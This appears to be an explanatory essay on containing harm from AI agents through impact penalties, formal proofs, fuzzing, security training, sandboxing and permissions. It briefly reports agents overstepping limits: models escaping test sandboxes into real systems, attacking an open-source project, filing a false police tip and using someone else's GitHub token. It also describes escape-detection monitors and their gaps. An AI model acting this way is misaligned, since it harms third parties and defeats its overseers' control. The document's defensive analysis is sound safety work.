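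They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that record ethical violations such as theft and betrayal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each judged one aspect of its options, such as honesty or harm. The default was the option with the fewest violations. The results for one game are averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
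|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the 15% target, the agent committed about 40% fewer violations than without a penalty and earned about the same reward. Stricter targets reduced the reward more. Overman and Bayati also report that the method kept harmful changes close to the target rate in a coding test.

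The penalty now measures change in the overseers' scores rather than change in the world. If every overseer gives a dangerous action the same score as the default, Δ is 0 and no value of λ can stop the agent from taking it. Their proof that a large enough λ always leads to the default therefore assumes that every other action has a penalty above zero. To adjust λ correctly, somebody must also notice each violation. In the game, another copy of Sonnet 4.5 identified violations at every step. They show that a delay of limited length does little harm to the long-run guarantee, but if nobody ever discovers a violation, the method treats that step as clean and lowers λ.

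## What can proofs, attack tests and limited permissions guarantee?

A proof can rule out one kind of failure for every input within stated limits, including inputs nobody has thought of. An attack test shows only that the attacks somebody tried failed. Limited permissions can contain the damage from a mistake nobody has found, but they don't stop an agent from misusing access it needs. Unlike an impact penalty, all three can work without changing what the agent tries to do.

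### How a machine checks a proof

Suppose a program reads a file of n bytes in pieces, keeps track of its position, and takes at most the remaining n − position bytes in each read. To prove that it never reads past the end, we show that the position never exceeds n. This is true at the start, when the position is 0. If it is true before a read, it is still true afterwards, because the read takes no more bytes than remain. It therefore holds after any number of reads, whatever the file contains.

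To make such a proof machine-checked, its author writes every step in a formal language. A program called a proof checker then confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, so nobody has to trust the author. Kleppmann (2025) notes in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI model hallucinates nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model has to try again. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program.

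The obstacle to proving software correct has been the labour it takes. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel (the core program of an operating system). According to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), seL4 took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had done this kind of work on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of functions that other programs can use.

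The project turned 239 fuzz harnesses into theorems, so nobody wrote these specifications by hand. Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures, and a harness is a small program that passes those inputs to a library. Many open-source projects already keep one. According to Lim and colleagues, software compiles a library and its harness into a single program, with extra checks that turn an invalid memory access into a crash. It then generates the statement to prove, which is roughly that this program never crashes on any input smaller than 64 MB. Claude writes a proof in the language Rocq, and Rocq's checker accepts or rejects it. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the statement for the patched version.

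An agent could make this job easy by removing everything that might crash. To discourage that, the project penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged every patch for auditing.

A proof typically runs to about 600,000 lines. The total is about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's Russian summary of the project, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The work also exposed hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach.

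Most of these theorems are weaker than seL4's, so the comparison with 20 person-years isn't entirely fair. The seL4 team proved that the kernel follows a detailed specification, while the new proofs mainly show that a program doesn't crash. Some also cover checks written into the harness, such as whether data that has been compressed and then decompressed matches the original. OpenNET also mentions a proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its format.

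### What one proof leaves out

One of the libraries is cJSON, about 4,000 lines of C code for reading and writing JSON, a common text format for data. The theorem guarantees that the cJSON harness finishes normally, without a memory error or a failed check, on every input below 64 MB. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so nobody could test them all.

But the harness calls only 6.5% of cJSON's functions, and the proof doesn't cover programs that use the others or that call the same functions in a different order. The guarantee applies to a program that runs a single thread (one sequence of instructions at a time) on a RISC-V processor, with all its code in one file. Most servers have x86 processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof for a complete x86 program, so the restriction to RISC-V may not last long. The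 64 MB limit is a setting, but anyone who raises it has to produce the proof again.

Lim and colleagues built a small library to show how a correct proof can coexist with a serious bug. When reading an n-byte file, its read function should copy at most the n − position bytes that remain, but it copies up to n. The proof covers only a harness that opens a file, reads once and closes it. On the first read the position is 0, so the two limits are equal and the proof succeeds. If another program reads a 64-byte file in 40-byte pieces, the second read should stop after the remaining 24 bytes. Instead it copies 40, and the last 16 come from whatever is next in memory, which could be somebody's password.

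The example is invented, but the gap it illustrates is large. Across 29 of the libraries with published proofs, the harnesses included an average of 22.1% of the available functions. Lim and colleagues had AI agents write broader harnesses, which try any permitted sequence of calls and include an average of 89.3% of the functions. Fuzzing with these harnesses exposed new bugs. The researchers released the broader harnesses as open challenges because proofs about them are harder. The prover has to find statements, like the one about the position, that stay true through any sequence of calls.

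Every such proof also assumes that the theorem expresses what people want, that the model of the processor and operating system matches the real ones, and that the checker itself works. The checker can't test these assumptions.

When using proofs to rule out hidden vulnerabilities, the main danger is proving the wrong theorem. A logic bug is a conflict between what software does and the implicit rules for how it should work. According to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The LocalAI function that would read any file on the server had this kind of bug. A correct proof that the function never crashes could leave the flaw in place.

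People can at least test a specification that they can't prove right. In another part of the project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. To compare it with real Python, more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs were run on both this interpreter and the standard one. OpenNET reports that the results agreed for 99.95% of the programs and that the differences in the other 850 or so were known edge cases.

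### Fuzzing ten programs that agents wrote

Fuzzing doesn't require a theorem, only a way to recognise a failure, usually a crash or a hang (when a program runs without finishing). Black-box fuzzing sends a program random data without looking inside it. Coverage-guided fuzzing starts from sample inputs and changes them at random. When a changed input reaches a new part of the code, the fuzzer keeps that input and makes further changes to it.

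In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) used both methods to compare AI-written code with established human code. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 and smaller models wrote C versions of ten Linux utilities from the documentation, without access to the original code. The programs ranged from about 400 to almost 20,000 lines. Separate agents audited each program, first against the documentation and then for security, and sent it back for repairs. The researchers barred the agents from fuzzing their own programs, to keep the final test independent.

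The black-box tests used 4,280 inputs (about 12 GB of data), and some of the coverage-guided tests ran for days. Together they found 24 distinct failures.

| Version | Crashes | Hangs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 15 | 4 | 19 |
| AI-written | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Both crashes in the AI-written programs came from older libraries they relied on. With strict instructions and repeated audits, agents can evidently write code that crashes less often than well-known human code. But some of the advantage came from handling fewer kinds of input. The new version of tnftp, a file transfer program, avoided one crash because it silently drops characters outside the basic English set. The new version of dash, which runs typed commands, rejects an unusual construction that crashes the original.

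These results don't contradict the high rates of insecure code in the security benchmarks. Agents in the benchmarks had no instructions about security, while these agents had secure coding rules. Fuzzing for crashes also can't detect most of the logic flaws the benchmarks test for.

It can't detect unfinished work either. In the new version of less, a program for displaying text, eleven options did nothing, which doesn't cause a crash. All eleven remained after four audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. The new version of make, which builds software from source code, passed its agent-written tests and more than 20 audits but could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers discovered this by trying to build the Linux kernel and 17 other pieces of software with it, and the repairs took about another week.

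Fuzzing can itself have side effects. Random text sent to a command-line program is sometimes a valid command and could in principle restart the machine, so Shafique and colleagues ran such programs inside isolated containers.

### Why a clean test is not a proof

Black-box fuzzing found seven crashes, and coverage-guided fuzzing found ten different ones. For example, the human-written version of make passed every black-box test but crashed under coverage-guided fuzzing, so a team that had used only black-box fuzzing would have missed the crash.

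Longer testing doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a program fails only when eight particular bytes of its input have one exact value. There are 2^64 possible values, so a fuzzer that tries a million per second would need about 585,000 years to go through them all. Coverage guidance can shorten the search enormously if the program checks the bytes one at a time, because each correct byte reaches new code, but it helps much less if the program checks all eight at once.

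Replaying a known attack is more precise. A tester runs a working attack from an old vulnerability against the new code, as Wu and colleagues do in their security tests. In another benchmark of this kind, cited by Shafique and colleagues, the best agent produced correct and secure code 23.8% of the time. A failed replay shows only that this attack doesn't work in this configuration, and a slightly different one still might. For example, Python's extraction filter stops archives that use double dots, but attackers could defeat its first version with links.

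### Training agents on attack tests

Developers can also use attack tests to train agents. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) first compared two models on tasks for which both wrote working code. The less secure model, Qwen 3.5 35B, was less than half as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to plan and test effectively for the hidden security requirements.

They then trained Qwen on 1,648 examples, which included planning for security and writing security tests as well as ordinary and secure coding. After that they tried two further methods. One was reinforcement learning with a score based on tests:

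| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No change to the code | −1 |
| A change that can't be applied | −0.75 |
| Fails both functional and security tests | −0.5 |
| Works but is insecure | 0.5 |
| Works and is secure | 1 |

The other method gave a copy of the model hints about the vulnerability, then trained the model to imitate that copy without seeing the hints. This improved security but made the code work less often, because the model sometimes prioritized security over the task.

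SecureVibe raised the share of working, secure solutions by 6.9 percentage points on BaxBench, where agents build web applications. The share also rose for kinds of weakness that were absent from the training tasks, by 7.1 points on BaxBench and 11.5 points on SusVibes, a benchmark of changes to real projects.

This is some of the best evidence so far that caution learned on checkable harms carries over to others, since no test during training had penalised those weaknesses. But only working solutions count towards the score, and training also raised their share on SusVibes by up to 13.6 points, so part of the gain may come from better programming rather than greater caution. Wang and colleagues could separate the two effects by comparing the share of working solutions that are secure before and after training. The training makes flaws less frequent but doesn't guarantee that any particular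 program is free of them.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Restrictions on an agent's actions can prevent harm even if nobody understands its code. They are useful for well-behaved agents too. Rashidi's survey of 39 papers, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), points out that even a perfectly aligned model can execute a dangerous action if the system around it allows it.

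Isolation means running an agent in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems. Least privilege means giving it only the permissions its task needs, and only while it needs them. One system in Rashidi's survey withdraws each permission as soon as the relevant part of the task ends, so a credential the agent kept after that would be useless.

An operation is reversible if the operator can undo it. The usual method is to save the state of the system beforehand, which used to be slow. Rashidi describes a system that saves only what has changed and can restore an earlier state in less than ten milliseconds.

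Logs record what an agent did, and agent identifiers let the people it affects find out who is responsible. An identifier could be a line in a message or web request that names the agent and gives its operator's contact details. In the incidents of 2026, an identifier would have let the owners of the affected systems contact someone who had the agent's logs.

### Would the August 2026 safeguards have helped?

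On August 31, 2026, Anthropic described how it had changed its safeguards after its models broke into real systems. It acknowledged that its tests had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

By default, cybersecurity tests should now run in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and testers should verify this before each evaluation. A classifier monitors for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Testers should also confirm that each challenge is solvable, and should state its limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"), which can be false.

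Anthropic had already begun to harden its systems in April. Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, fewer accounts have permanent access to model weights or customer data, and internal services must verify each other's identity before communicating. Anthropic had overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by outside partners.

| Incident | What could have prevented it | What could have shortened it |
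|---|---|---|
| Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests | Verified isolation | Alarm on internet access |
| Attack on an open-source project in the UK test | Possibly, clearer limits and a solvable task | Monitoring against the permitted scope |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | No permission to submit forms | Agent identifier in the submission |
| Use of another person's GitHub token | Credentials that expire | Log of who used each token |

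The four break-ins are the clearest case for isolation. All of them required an internet connection that nobody had meant to provide, so a sealed sandbox would have prevented them whatever the agents believed about their surroundings. If isolation had still failed, an alarm on the connection could have cut the time to detection from months to minutes.

Isolation couldn't have solved the UK case in the same way, because the institute had deliberately switched on internet access. Monitoring could have stopped a run at its first unauthorised action, but only if the monitor recognised the action as unauthorised. For tests that need the internet, Anthropic says it will work with outside evaluators to find out whether they can reliably detect and halt such runs.

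The August safeguards were poorly suited to cases like the police tip. Anthropic had searched records of recent tests of unreleased models for sandboxes that were misconfigured or that a model had escaped. The tip, which Anthropic found four weeks after describing the safeguards, came from a released model that had used a page it was supposed to visit. A better approach may be to control the requests that a browser agent sends to a website instead of its individual clicks, as one system in Rashidi's survey does. Anything that changes the site has to arrive as a request, so an agent with permission only to fetch pages could have read about the murder but probably couldn't have submitted the form.

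Somebody still has to think of the forms that harm could take. According to Rashidi, every enforcement method in the survey assumes that whoever writes the rules is honest, and none addresses mistakes in the rules. Permissions are also too coarse to stop many side effects. An agent whose task requires permission to edit a calendar can use that permission to move the wrong meeting. One study in the survey found that agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%, and none of the papers on access control deals with this problem.

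### What would catch the archive importer?

A sandbox around the coding agent does not protect the server from the flaw in the archive importer, because the importer is the product the user asked for and will leave the sandbox. To contain the damage, the restrictions have to apply to the importer when it runs on the server.

| Response | Names with double dots | Links that point outside the folder |
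|---|---|---|
| Proof that the importer never crashes | Misses the flaw | Misses the flaw |
| Proof that it writes only inside its folder | Rules out the flaw | Rules it out if the model of the file system includes links |
| Ordinary fuzzing | Almost certainly misses it | Almost certainly misses it |
| Replay of the double-dot attack | Finds it | Misses it |
| Permission to write only in the import folder | Blocks the harmful write | Blocks the harmful write |
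| Backups and logs | Help with repair after discovery | Help with repair after discovery |

Ordinary fuzzing fails here because random data rarely forms a valid archive, and saving a file in the wrong place doesn't cause a crash that would reveal the flaw. A tester could generate valid archives with strange names and check for new files outside the folder. But anyone who adds that check already suspects this kind of flaw, and could replay the attack directly.

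Limiting the importer's permissions is the only response in the table that needs no knowledge of either attack. The operating system blocks writes outside the folder, whatever trick the archive uses. An attacker could still overwrite other people's documents inside the folder, since the importer needs permission to write there. Backups would let the owner restore those documents, but wouldn't make anything the attacker had copied secret again.

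### Comparing the costs

An administrator can restrict one importer to one folder in a few minutes, but restricting a whole company's agents takes much longer. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some remained paused at the end of August. Isolation can also slow agents down. In one system that Rashidi describes, the overhead was below 30% for most of the requests tested.

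Replaying an attack usually takes seconds, but somebody has to write each attack first. Fuzzing needs little supervision once set up, but people have to work out which reported failures are real. Proofs take the most computation of the three, and Lim and colleagues list the computation needed to generate them as an unsolved problem. A proof also applies to only one version of the program, so developers have to repair it whenever the code changes.

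Proofs therefore make most sense for small components that many programs share and that rarely change. If an archive library came with a proof that it never writes outside the chosen folder, thousands of programs that import it could rely on the proof, as long as they met its assumptions. For code that an agent will soon rewrite, tight permissions and replaying a few attacks are probably a better use of effort.

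None of these measures can undo an effect that has already reached a third party, such as a package somebody has installed or a false message somebody has read. Good logs and identifiers help the operator find the people affected sooner and send a correction, but some may already have acted on the message. Operators can hold outgoing messages until a person approves them, but this prevents harm only if the person reads each message carefully, which approval fatigue makes less likely.
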